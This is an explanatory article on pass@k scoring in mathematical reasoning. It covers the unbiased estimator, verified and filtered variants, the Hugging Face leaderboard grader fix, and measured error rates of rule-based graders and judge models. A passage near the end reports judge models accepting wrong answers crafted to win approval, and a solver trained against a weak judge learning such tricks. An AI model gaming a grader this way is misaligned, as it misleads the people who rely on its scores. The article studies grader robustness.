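# Pass@k in mathematical reasoning: standard scores, verified scores and independent answer checking

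## What pass@k measures and how a second check changes it

Pass@k is the share of problems in a test set that a language model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@64 gives full credit for a problem even if the model solves it only once in 64 attempts. Some papers call the score pass@N. It is common in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily. With a small k, it describes what a user can expect from a few tries. With k in the hundreds or thousands, researchers have taken it as an estimate of which problems a model can solve at all.

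A pass@k score depends on the procedure that decides whether an attempt is correct. In mathematics, this is usually a short program that compares the final answer with an answer key. The program does not check the reasoning and can parse the answer incorrectly, so evaluators sometimes run a second, separate check. This may leave the score unchanged or change it greatly, depending on k and on which attempts it covers.

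### How a solver produces an attempt

A mathematics benchmark is a list of problems, each with a reference answer that the benchmark treats as correct. The model being tested, called the solver, writes a solution to each problem, ending in a final answer. Each complete attempt is called a sample. A grader is any procedure that decides whether a sample counts as correct. Most benchmarks use a rule-based grader, a program that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. The grader can also be a second language model, called a judge model.

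Two samples for the same problem differ because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random. The model gives every candidate token a score z, and the sampling program picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, or odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and the program picks the less likely token about 6% of the time. At T = 2 the odds are 2 to 1, and the program picks it a third of the time. Higher temperatures therefore give more varied samples. Near T = 0 the model writes almost the same solution every time, so further attempts add little.

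A second setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, often 0.95. The token limit caps the length of the whole output. A solver that is still writing when it reaches the limit has not yet stated a final answer, so the grader marks the sample wrong. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, point out that this counts the sample as a failure even though the model may not have made a mistake. Their settings are typical of current practice, with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The same solver can have quite different pass@k scores under different settings.

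### The definition and its estimator

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ code. They reported its "success rate at B", the fraction of test examples for which it produced an accepted program within B trials. The system searched for candidates in order of probability, starting with the most probable, so the trials were not independent draws. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the present form of the metric in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 hand-written Python problems. They graded the programs with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Researchers later adopted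 the metric for mathematics, comparing each model's answer with a reference answer instead of using unit tests.

For a single problem, let p be the probability that one sample is correct. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark's score is the average of this quantity over its problems. The calculation has to happen problem by problem, with the averaging last. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows how much goes wrong otherwise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves an average problem of the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. Putting 27% into the formula gives 96% at ten tries. The measured success rates of the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and extra tries on those are nearly worthless.

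The true p is unknown, so evaluators must estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. The direct way is to draw k samples per problem and note whether any of them is correct. This gives the right value on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, and the score jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 samples, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed

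1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The formula answers a simple question about the samples already in hand. If someone picks k of the n samples at random, how likely is the pick to contain a correct one? There are C(n, k) possible picks, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of wrong samples. The ratio is the chance of an all-wrong pick, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success. When fewer than k samples are wrong, no pick can be all wrong, and the estimate is 1.

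Suppose a problem has n = 16 samples, of which c = 3 are correct, and k = 4. There are 1,820 ways to pick four samples, and 715 of them use only the thirteen wrong ones. The chance that all four are wrong is therefore 715/1,820, or 39.3%, so the estimate of pass@4 is 60.7%. Drawing the samples one at a time gives the same chance, 13/16 × 12/15 × 11/14 × 10/13. Software multiplies term by term in a similar way because the binomial coefficients become very large when n is 200.

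The estimator is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions it averages out to the true pass@k. The reason is that any k of the n samples amount to a genuine run of k attempts, with a chance of success of exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. The formula averages the outcomes of all possible runs of this kind, and an average of quantities with the same expected value has that expected value too. The overlap between the runs does not matter for this. Chen and colleagues give an algebraic proof. The number of correct samples c follows a binomial distribution, and the identity C(n − i, k) × C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, i) turns the expected chance of an all-wrong pick into

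Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from 0 to n − k.

Factoring out (1 − p)^k leaves the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which add up to 1. The expected chance of an all-wrong pick is therefore (1 − p)^k, as required.

Estimating p by c/n and substituting it into the definition gives a result that is too low on average. In the example, it gives 1 − (13/16)^4, or 56.4%, about four points lower than the unbiased estimate. The bias arises because the function 1 − (1 − x)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. When p = 1/2 and n = k = 2, for instance, the true pass@2 is 75%. Neither sample is correct with probability 1/4, exactly one is correct with probability 1/2, and both are correct with probability 1/4. Substituting c/n gives 0, 75% and 100% in these cases,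 which average to 62.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The unbiased formula gives 0, 100% and 100%, which average to 75%.

Chen and colleagues describe the plug-in as drawing k samples from the pool with replacement, so the same sample can come up twice, and a repeat adds no new chance of success. They found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k, so a model can look better just because someone drew more samples from it. The gap is large when k is close to n. In an example from Lee (2025), *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, with n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, the unbiased formula gives 91.7% and the plug-in 83.2%. The bias comes from the curvature, since the plug-in would be exact if c/n equalled p. At k = 1 the curve is a straight line, and both formulas reduce to c/n. Lee attributes the bias to the difference between drawing with and without replacement, but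 that difference explains only the gap between the two formulas on the same data.

Many evaluators set n equal to k to save computation, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* The estimate is still unbiased, but it is then either 0 or 1 for each problem, and a single sample can decide which.

### Accuracy, voting and best-of-n

Average accuracy, or pass@1, measures how often a user who takes the first answer gets a correct one. Two other common scores also use many samples but grade only one answer. In majority voting, the system submits the most common final answer. In best-of-n, it submits the sample that a scoring model rates highest.

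Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct. The system doesn't have to choose among them, so the metric assumes that someone can recognise a correct sample. Chen and colleagues describe it as equivalent to letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. In their experiments, a version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% with a hundred samples and the oracle. When the system instead submitted the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%, capturing only about a sixth of the apparent gain.

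The gap is as wide in mathematics. Iyengar reports that majority voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stays near 43% on MATH while pass@k climbs to 98%. This can happen in the problem with three correct samples out of sixteen if five of the thirteen wrong samples share an answer, because the vote then goes to that answer. If these proportions match the solver's true answer probabilities, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, while pass@k keeps rising towards 100%.

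How much this matters depends on the use. A programmer with good unit tests, or a mathematician who can run each attempt through a formal proof checker, has something close to the oracle. Someone who asks for the answer to an ordinary exam problem does not have the reference answer, so for them pass@k is an upper limit on what any method of choosing among k samples could achieve.

Several groups have proposed scores that measure reliability instead. Liu and colleagues defined G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a fraction τ of the k samples is correct. Pass@k is the limiting case in which τ goes to zero and one correct sample is enough. For the problem with 3 correct samples out of 16, pass@4 is 60.7%, but the chance that at least two of the four are correct is 13.6%. Models from 2024 and early 2025 scored much lower on the strict version, in which every sample must be correct. OpenAI's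 o1-mini averaged 60.3% accuracy on 45 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but scored 15.6% when all 16 samples had to be correct.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) define Cover@τ in *Beyond Pass@k* as the share of problems on which the solver's success rate is at least τ. In their example, one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. As k grows, the first model's pass@k rises towards 100% and the second's stays at 50%, but the second model has the higher Cover@τ at any τ above 50%. They also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 64, 96% of the weight falls on values of τ below 5%, which is why pass@k at large k is a poor measure of dependable performance.

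*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead treating the success rate as an unknown quantity and reporting a Bayesian estimate with a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value. It advises against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap. If the evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, the method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does but adds the interval. All of these scores, however, assume the grader's marks are correct.

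### Re-grading every sample and filtering the accepted ones

Standard pass@k uses the marks from the benchmark's usual comparison of final answers. Verified pass@k applies the formula after a separate grader re-checks the samples. The re-check can take two forms, which behave differently.

In re-grading, the second grader marks all n samples afresh, including those that the first grader rejected. The new count of correct samples may be higher or lower than c, so the score can rise or fall. In the earlier problem, the first grader accepted 3 of 16 samples. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors, gives the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and so treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. If two of the thirteen rejected samples were rejected because of such a mismatch, a better grader raises the count to 5, and pass@4 goes from 60.7%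 to 81.9%. If the better grader instead finds that one of the three accepted samples has a wrong answer, the count falls to 2 and pass@4 drops to 45.0%.

In the other form, filtering, the second grader checks only the samples that the first one accepted, and the evaluator replaces c with d, the number that both approve. Since d cannot exceed c, filtering can never raise the score. If the second grader approves one of the three accepted samples, d = 1 and pass@4 falls from 60.7% to 25%, the chance that a random pick of four of the sixteen samples includes the one both graders approved.

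The main example of filtering is CoT-Pass@k, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to the answer. A sample counts only if its final answer is correct and a judge model approves its reasoning. The estimator is otherwise unchanged. They proposed the metric because of a dispute over whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

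Comparing final answers with the key cannot settle such a dispute, because a lucky guess counts as correct. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. An untuned model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries. Blind guessing among 30 answers would succeed 3.3% of the time at k = 1 and 88.6% of the time at k = 64. Even perfect re-grading would not change these scores, because the answers are correct, so lucky guesses can be removed only by checking the reasoning.

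Human readers have confirmed that flawed solutions with correct answers are a problem for pass@k in particular. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions step by step for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misread concepts, ignoring harmless slips. For a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model on AIME problems, pass@N was far above best-of-N under automatic marking. The gap was much smaller after the human check, because for many of the problems that only pass@N had counted as solved, the answer was right but the argument was bad. One would expect this, since pass@N counts a problem as solved if a single answer matches. The models dated from 2024 and did not write the long reasoning that later models do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

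Filtering rechecks only the samples that the first grader accepted, so it corrects false acceptances (wrong samples marked correct) but not false rejections (correct samples marked wrong). It may also change what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi observe that whether accepting a right answer with flawed steps is a grading mistake depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. The standard score errs in counting such a sample only if the aim is to count sound solutions rather than right answers.

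A filter can only lower scores, but it can still change which of two solvers is ahead. Suppose that on the same problem solver A has three samples with the right answer and solver B has two. Standard pass@4 is 60.7% for A and 45.0% for B. If only one of A's three correct samples survives the filter and both of B's do, A's score falls to 25.0% and B's stays at 45.0%.

Judge models do not always give the same verdict twice, so Wen and colleagues had the judge read each solution several times and combined the verdicts under three rules, which required at least one, a majority or all of them to be favourable. The choice of rule can change d. For example, the judge might read each of the three accepted samples three times and approve the first sample three times, the second twice and the third once. If one favourable verdict is enough, d is 3 and pass@4 stays at 60.7%. Under the majority rule,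 d is 2 and the score is 45.0%. If all verdicts must be favourable, d is 1 and the score is 25.0%.

Repeating the check helps most when the judge's errors are independent. If a judge wrongly approves a flawed solution 10% of the time, a majority of three independent readings would do so only 2.8% of the time. The real improvement is much smaller, because a solution that a judge wrongly approves once tends to be approved again, both by that judge and by others. In Iyengar's data from MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Iyengar also shows that voting over more readings lowers the share of correct samples among those accepted when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges on MATH-500 met that condition.

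### How grader errors grow with k

A grader that is wrong once in a hundred times is accurate enough for pass@1, but at large k it can produce a score that has little to do with the solver's ability.

Let p again be the true probability that a sample is correct. Let f be the rate of false acceptance, the probability that the grader accepts a sample that is wrong, and r the rate of false rejection, the probability that it rejects one that is correct. The grader accepts a sample in two ways: the sample is correct and escapes false rejection, or it is wrong and slips through. The acceptance rate is therefore

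a = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

and if the errors strike each sample independently, the measured score on the problem is

1 − (1 − a)^k.

The true pass@k has the same formula, with p in place of a. Taking k samples amplifies any difference between a and p, however small, just as it amplifies the solver's real ability.

Suppose first that the solver cannot solve the problem, so p = 0, and that f is 1%. Then a is also 1%. The measured score is 1% at k = 1, which is easy to overlook, but it rises to 47% at k = 64 because the grader has 64 chances to accept a wrong solution.

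Errors of this size can also give two equally good solvers different scores. If both have p = 2%, and the grader makes no mistakes on the first solver's samples but accepts 1% of the second solver's wrong ones, then at k = 64 the first scores 72.6% and the second 85.6%. The table shows how scores change as k grows in these cases and in two with false rejections.

| Problem and grader | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
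|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, f = 1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 92.4% |
| p = 2%, no grader errors | 2.0% | 7.8% | 27.6% | 72.6% | 99.4% |
| p = 2%, f = 1% | 3.0% | 11.4% | 38.4% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| p = 2%, r = 20%, independent | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.7% | 64.4% | 98.4% |
| p = 2%, r = 100%, unreadable format | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second solver's false lead is one point at k = 1 and thirteen points at k = 64. By k = 256 it has almost vanished because both solvers score close to 100%. An evaluator can quickly estimate the risk by multiplying k by f, since false acceptances can add at most that much to the score on any problem. With f = 1%, the bound is 4 points at k = 4, which is acceptable for many comparisons, and 64 points at k = 64.

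A judge model can accept far more than 1% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of them on MATH-500. The rate f can also differ between solvers. The survey reports that a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weaker solver but only 17% from a stronger one, so f rose from 32% to 83%. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) also found on two programming benchmarks that a model's false positive rate is strongly correlated with its accuracy on a single sample.

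Filtering by final answer prevents some false acceptances. When a judge model sees only samples with the right final answer, a solver that never reaches that answer scores zero at every k, provided the first grader makes no false acceptances. Among samples that do reach the right answer, the judge's false acceptances still inflate the score as k grows. If a solver guesses the right answer in 10% of its samples, never by sound reasoning, its verified score should be zero. But a judge that approves 20% of flawed arguments would accept 2% of the solver's samples (10% × 20%), giving a verified score of 72.6% at k = 64, compared with a standard score of 99.9%.

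For a user who has to rely on the same grader, drawing more samples does not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. The share of accepted samples that are correct is p(1 − r)/a, which does not depend on k. For the solver with p = 2% and f = 1%, this share is 67%. Iyengar shows that a user who submits a random accepted sample succeeds with a probability equal to this share times the chance that the grader accepts at least one sample. At k = 64 that probability is 57%, against a measured pass@64 of 85.6%, and it cannot exceed 67% for any k. Stroebl and colleagues likewise concluded that resampling code cannot reduce the chance that an accepted program is wrong, so accuracy has a limit that more computing cannot remove.

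False rejections that are independent from sample to sample reduce p to p(1 − r). With r = 20%, the solver needs about a quarter more samples to reach the same score. In the table, the shortfall widens to eight points at k = 64 and then narrows to one point at k = 256, because a solver that keeps producing correct samples will eventually have one accepted.

That reasoning fails when the grader rejects the same thing every time. Suppose a solver always writes the answer as a fraction and the grader can read only decimals. Then r is 100% on that problem, and if f is zero, the measured score is zero at every k. If this happens on five problems out of a hundred, no number of samples will lift the score above 95%. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, it doesn't depend on the problem or the response. They call it systematic if it depends on some property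 of the response, such as its format. In their survey, rule-based graders for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, often over format or notation, while judge models err more often by accepting wrong ones.

Whether errors cluster on particular problems thus matters as much as their average rate, and clustering has opposite effects for false acceptances and false rejections. Take a hundred problems that a solver never solves and a grader with an average false acceptance rate of 1%. If the errors are spread evenly, the grader will credit the solver with about 47 of the problems at k = 64. If they all fall on one problem, where the grader accepts every wrong answer, the solver gets credit for only that problem at every k. False rejections do little harm at large k if they are spread evenly, but clustered ones still lower the score. To correct a pass@k score, an evaluator therefore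 needs to know not only the grader's average error rate but also how the errors are distributed over the problems and whether they are the same for every solver in the comparison.

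## The leaderboard that marked correct answers wrong

For months, a grader that rejected correct answers because of how models wrote them distorted a widely used public ranking of language models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, compared models whose weights anyone can download. Its mathematics test, MATH-Hard, consisted of 1,324 problems from the highest difficulty level of the MATH benchmark. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the test's rule-based grader with Math-Verify and re-graded all 3,751 submitted models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) lists the old grader's failures and the changes in the ranking.

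The leaderboard reported accuracy, not pass@k at large k. The case is still relevant to pass@k because evaluators use the same kind of grader, including Math-Verify itself, to count the correct samples, c, in the pass@k formula.

### Extracting, parsing and comparing

A rule-based grader extracts the answer, parses it and compares it with the reference. An error in any of these steps can make it reject a correct answer.

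To make answers easy to extract, the leaderboard showed the model five worked examples before each problem. Each example ended with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct", a phrase taken from the evaluation of Minerva, an earlier mathematics model from Google. The grader searched the output for this phrase and extracted the text in place of [ANSWER]. One model instead ended its solution with "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars", using the LaTeX command that draws a frame around an answer. Some families of models typically present their answers this way. The grader did not find the phrase, so it recorded no answer and marked the problem wrong.

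Parsing turns a string of characters into something a program can calculate with. The old grader passed the extracted text to SymPy, a software library for algebra, but parsing failed on matrices, percent signs and intervals such as (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞). The parser could also misread an answer. One model used the required phrase and gave the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, but the parser kept only the 0.

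The old grader failed to match equal answers written in different forms, such as "k = 1" and 1. It also failed to match two identical matrices, and it rejected 0.333333 when the reference answer was 1/3. Whether that last rejection is a mistake depends partly on policy, since 0.333333 is a rounded value. A grader that accepts it needs a tolerance, the largest difference it ignores, and if the tolerance is too large, the grader will also accept wrong answers.

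Math-Verify follows the same three steps with broader rules. It recognises boxed answers and several other ways of stating a result, parses sets, intervals and matrices, and allows for rounding.

### What the new grader changed

On average, a model was credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), and Hugging Face suggests this is because answers in these topics are often sets or matrices. Some models rose by nearly 90 points on these topics, so the old grader must have rejected almost all their correct answers.

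The scores of Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in boxes. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places on MATH-Hard, with models derived from Qwen just below them. The top four stayed the same on the overall leaderboard, which combined MATH-Hard with other tests, but many models further down moved, and some climbed 200 places or more.

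The old grader distorted the ranking because models lost different numbers of points depending on how often they ended with the phrase it expected. If every model had lost 4.66 points, the ranking would have been correct. Suppose two solvers each answer 60% of the problems correctly, but the first ends with the expected phrase 95% of the time and the second does so 10% of the time. If the grader makes no other mistakes, the first scores 57% and the second 6%.

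Drawing more samples would fix the second solver's low score only if its use of the phrase varied from sample to sample. If each sample has a 60% chance of solving any given problem and a random tenth of samples use the phrase, the solver's measured pass@64 is 98%.

Even without such an extreme mismatch, the choice of extraction method alone can shift a MATH score by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, who cite the technical report on the Tülu 3 family of open models.

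### Following the format as part of the test

Users had noticed the problem months earlier. In September 2024 the forum user SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, asked about a large gap between the mathematics scores of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow users' requests. The maintainers replied that the instruction-tuned model gave good answers in the wrong format, and that they penalised this deliberately. They argued that a good model should be able to copy the format of the examples in its prompt, because users rely on this when they want data laid out in a certain way, and that the low score showed when a model had become too tied to one format. SandInTheDunes objected that a good answer matters most to people using the model in practice.

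In October another user, ChuckMcSneed, raised the question again in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, pointing to the same model's low score. The maintainers confirmed that even a mathematically correct answer did not count if it fell outside the expected pattern. They said the test measured both mathematical ability and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This time they also acknowledged the limits of the approach and said they were considering a looser format.

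Their defence has some merit. A program that reads a model's output needs to find the answer in a known place, and a model that doesn't follow five examples of where to put it has a shortcoming. But when a single score covers two abilities, readers can't tell which one is missing. A solver might score 6% because it cannot do the mathematics or because it boxes its answers, and most readers of a mathematics ranking would assume the first.

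The defence also covers only the extraction step. The model that gave the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 had used the required phrase but lost the mark because of a parser fault. The same is true of any model that put an interval, a matrix or a rounded decimal in the right place. A separate format score would have kept the information the maintainers wanted without mixing it into the mathematics score.

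### How many correct answers the rules reject

Math-Verify still rejects some correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested it and two other rule-based graders on answers from several solvers to 1,000 problems from each of four collections used to train mathematics models. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. In a check on 1,000 answers, its labels agreed closely with those of two human readers (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

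The table shows their results for one strong solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The first figure in each cell is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts (1 minus the false rejection rate). The last column gives results on a separate collection that covers subjects such as physics and finance.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
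|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 100% / 92% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 78% | 100% / 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 100% / 95% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 58% |
| Math-Verify | 100% / 95% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 95% | 99% / 88% | 98% / 47% |

Over the four mathematics collections, recall averages 86% for VERL, 92% for Qwen-Math and 93% for Math-Verify. The 86% that Huang and colleagues give as the average recall of rule-based graders fits only VERL, the simplest of the three, which mostly compares strings. The correct answers that the rules rejected included 45°, where the reference answer was π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, where the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4".

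Recall was also lower for stronger solvers. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the correct answers from two models that write long chains of reasoning, and a larger share of the correct answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models can solve, whose answers are harder for the rules to match. A rule-based grader can therefore make a strong solver's lead look smaller than it is.

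A grader with high precision can still accept a significant share of wrong answers. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify's precision was 98.8% before rounding, so 1.2% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Suppose that 80 out of 100 answers are correct. With a recall of 88%, the grader accepts about 70 of them, along with 0.85 wrong answers on average. That is 4.3% of the 20 wrong answers, a rate that matters at large k. The true rate may be lower, because GPT-4o could have mislabelled some correct answers as wrong.

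In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited Prime Verifier, a common rule-based grader. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems. Among the solutions with a boxed answer, the grader rejected about 226,000. Two judge models re-checked the rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of those by hand and found only one that was wrong. The most common cause of these false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

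The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. The 87,000 answers make up less than 9% of all the solutions the model wrote. The share also depends heavily on how often the solver is right. If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones, 9% of the answers it rejects are correct when the solver is right half the time. When the solver is right 90% of the time, 47% of the answers the same grader rejects are correct.

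For MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi give rates that are easier to compare, taken from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and, as mentioned earlier, accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. As an example of a false rejection, Cai, Wang and colleagues describe a program that marks 12/36 wrong because the reference answer is 1/3.

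### Testing graders with rewritten answers

Most of these measurements rely on a language model to decide which answers are really correct. The method in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this. It rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a space. Any grader that rejects the result has made a mistake, so nobody needs to check the answer. Changing the meaning instead, for example by adding 1 to a number, tests for false acceptances.

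Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders. About 2,000 of the reference answers were artificial, added because forms such as sets and intervals are rare in existing collections. Each grader was scored only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. The table gives the share of harmless rewrites that each grader accepted.

| Grader | All reference answers | Without the artificial ones |
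|---|---|---|
| String comparison, from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and algebraic checks | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so an evaluator who reports using Math-Verify without naming the setting leaves out important information. The order of the top two graders depends on whether the artificial answers are counted.

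Hugging Face had said the problems described in its post were completely fixed. Under its default setting, Math-Verify still rejected 37% of the rewrites that changed only spacing or punctuation, and these rejections made up 93% of its failures. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals, although better handling of sets was one of the announced improvements. The spacing and punctuation faults should be easy to fix, since a grader can strip a final full stop before it parses the answer.

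The test added stray full stops and line breaks more often than real solvers do, so these percentages do not measure how often the graders fail in practice. Huang and colleagues measured Math-Verify's recall on actual answers at 88% to 95%, which is a better guide to how well it works in mathematics.

The cascade accepted every harmless rewrite on which it reached a verdict, but it crashed on or failed to parse the other 12.7%. It also accepted some wrong answers, because its numerical check ignores differences of up to one part in ten thousand. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000.

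In Xin's test, the cascade rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was above. The other three graders rejected all the off-by-one answers. The cascade's overall false acceptance rate of 16% on these cases reflects only the share of large reference answers in the test. The fault would never appear on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It could affect many problems in a set of counting problems with large answers, and a solver that often made small errors would benefit most.

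### Errors that repeat within a problem

If a grader repeatedly rejects correct answers to the same problem, the effect on pass@k does not fade as k grows. In a second study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined whether errors repeat in this way, using 24,998 problems and eight samples per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B. GRPO is a training method that compares several solutions to the same problem. The study measured the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent of the problem and 1 if the grader errs on either all eight samples of a problem or none.

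The estimated correlation was 0.53. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this to an effective sample size of 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, so eight samples give about as much information about the grader's error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots.

Part of this may not come from the grader. Samples for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together depending on how hard it is, and Xin cautions that the analysis does not separate this effect from the influence of the answer's form. Separating them is harder because the calculation used verdicts from rule-based graders without human labels. The 0.53 figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the answer's form matters. Still, fractions and square roots cluster while units do not, which is at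 least consistent with graders having trouble parsing certain kinds of expression.

Xin had human labels for a smaller set of 5,556 answers. Exact string matching agreed with these labels 75.9% of the time, and ignoring spacing and variant LaTeX commands raised agreement to 89.5%. A numerical check reached 98.2%, but it worked on only 31% of the answers. These rates would probably be higher on an ordinary benchmark, because the set deliberately included many answers on which the graders disagreed. They still show the usual trade-off, in which the most reliable rules apply to the fewest answers.

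### Rules first, then a judge model

A judge model can recognise that 45° equals π/4 without anyone writing a rule for it, but it can be fooled in new ways. Huang and colleagues gave judge models wrong answers made of stray symbols, meaningless text or phrases designed to win approval. One small mathematics model accepted 78% of the answers in its worst category. Larger judges did better on average, though the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math still accepted 12% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.2% for the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Judges trained to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning first were much harder to fool.

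When the researchers trained a solver using one of the weak judges to assign rewards, the solver learned such tricks after about 450 steps. A solver under evaluation gets no such training signal, so it is unlikely to learn them. But solvers sometimes produce empty or garbled answers by accident, and a weak judge may accept those too.

Several groups therefore run the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a judge model. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small judge model, for the same role, and Cai and colleagues describe the small model's re-check as an appeal. This arrangement saves computation and makes use of the rules' high precision. Because the judge re-checks only rejected answers, it can only raise a score, the reverse of the filtering in CoT-Pass@k.

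How well an appeal works depends on the judge. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify alone had 98.8% precision and 87.7% recall. Adding a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters raised recall to 90.3% but lowered precision to 95.4%. A model of similar size trained for grading did better, with 97.6% recall and 98.0% precision. But it also accepted up to 28.5% of the manipulated answers in one category, so good results on ordinary answers do not show that a judge resists manipulation.

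A poor judge can make the combination less accurate than the rules alone, because it may accept wrong answers that the rules correctly rejected. At the MATH-500 error rates from Cai and colleagues, the rules reject 10.4% of correct answers, so a solver that answers 70% of the problems correctly scores 62.7%. If the judge then re-checks the rejections with its usual error rates, it recovers most of the lost answers but also accepts 33.6% of the wrong ones, which raises the score to 78.9%. Adding the judge therefore replaces an underestimate of about 7 points with an overestimate of about 9. At large k, the false acceptances would distort the score far more.

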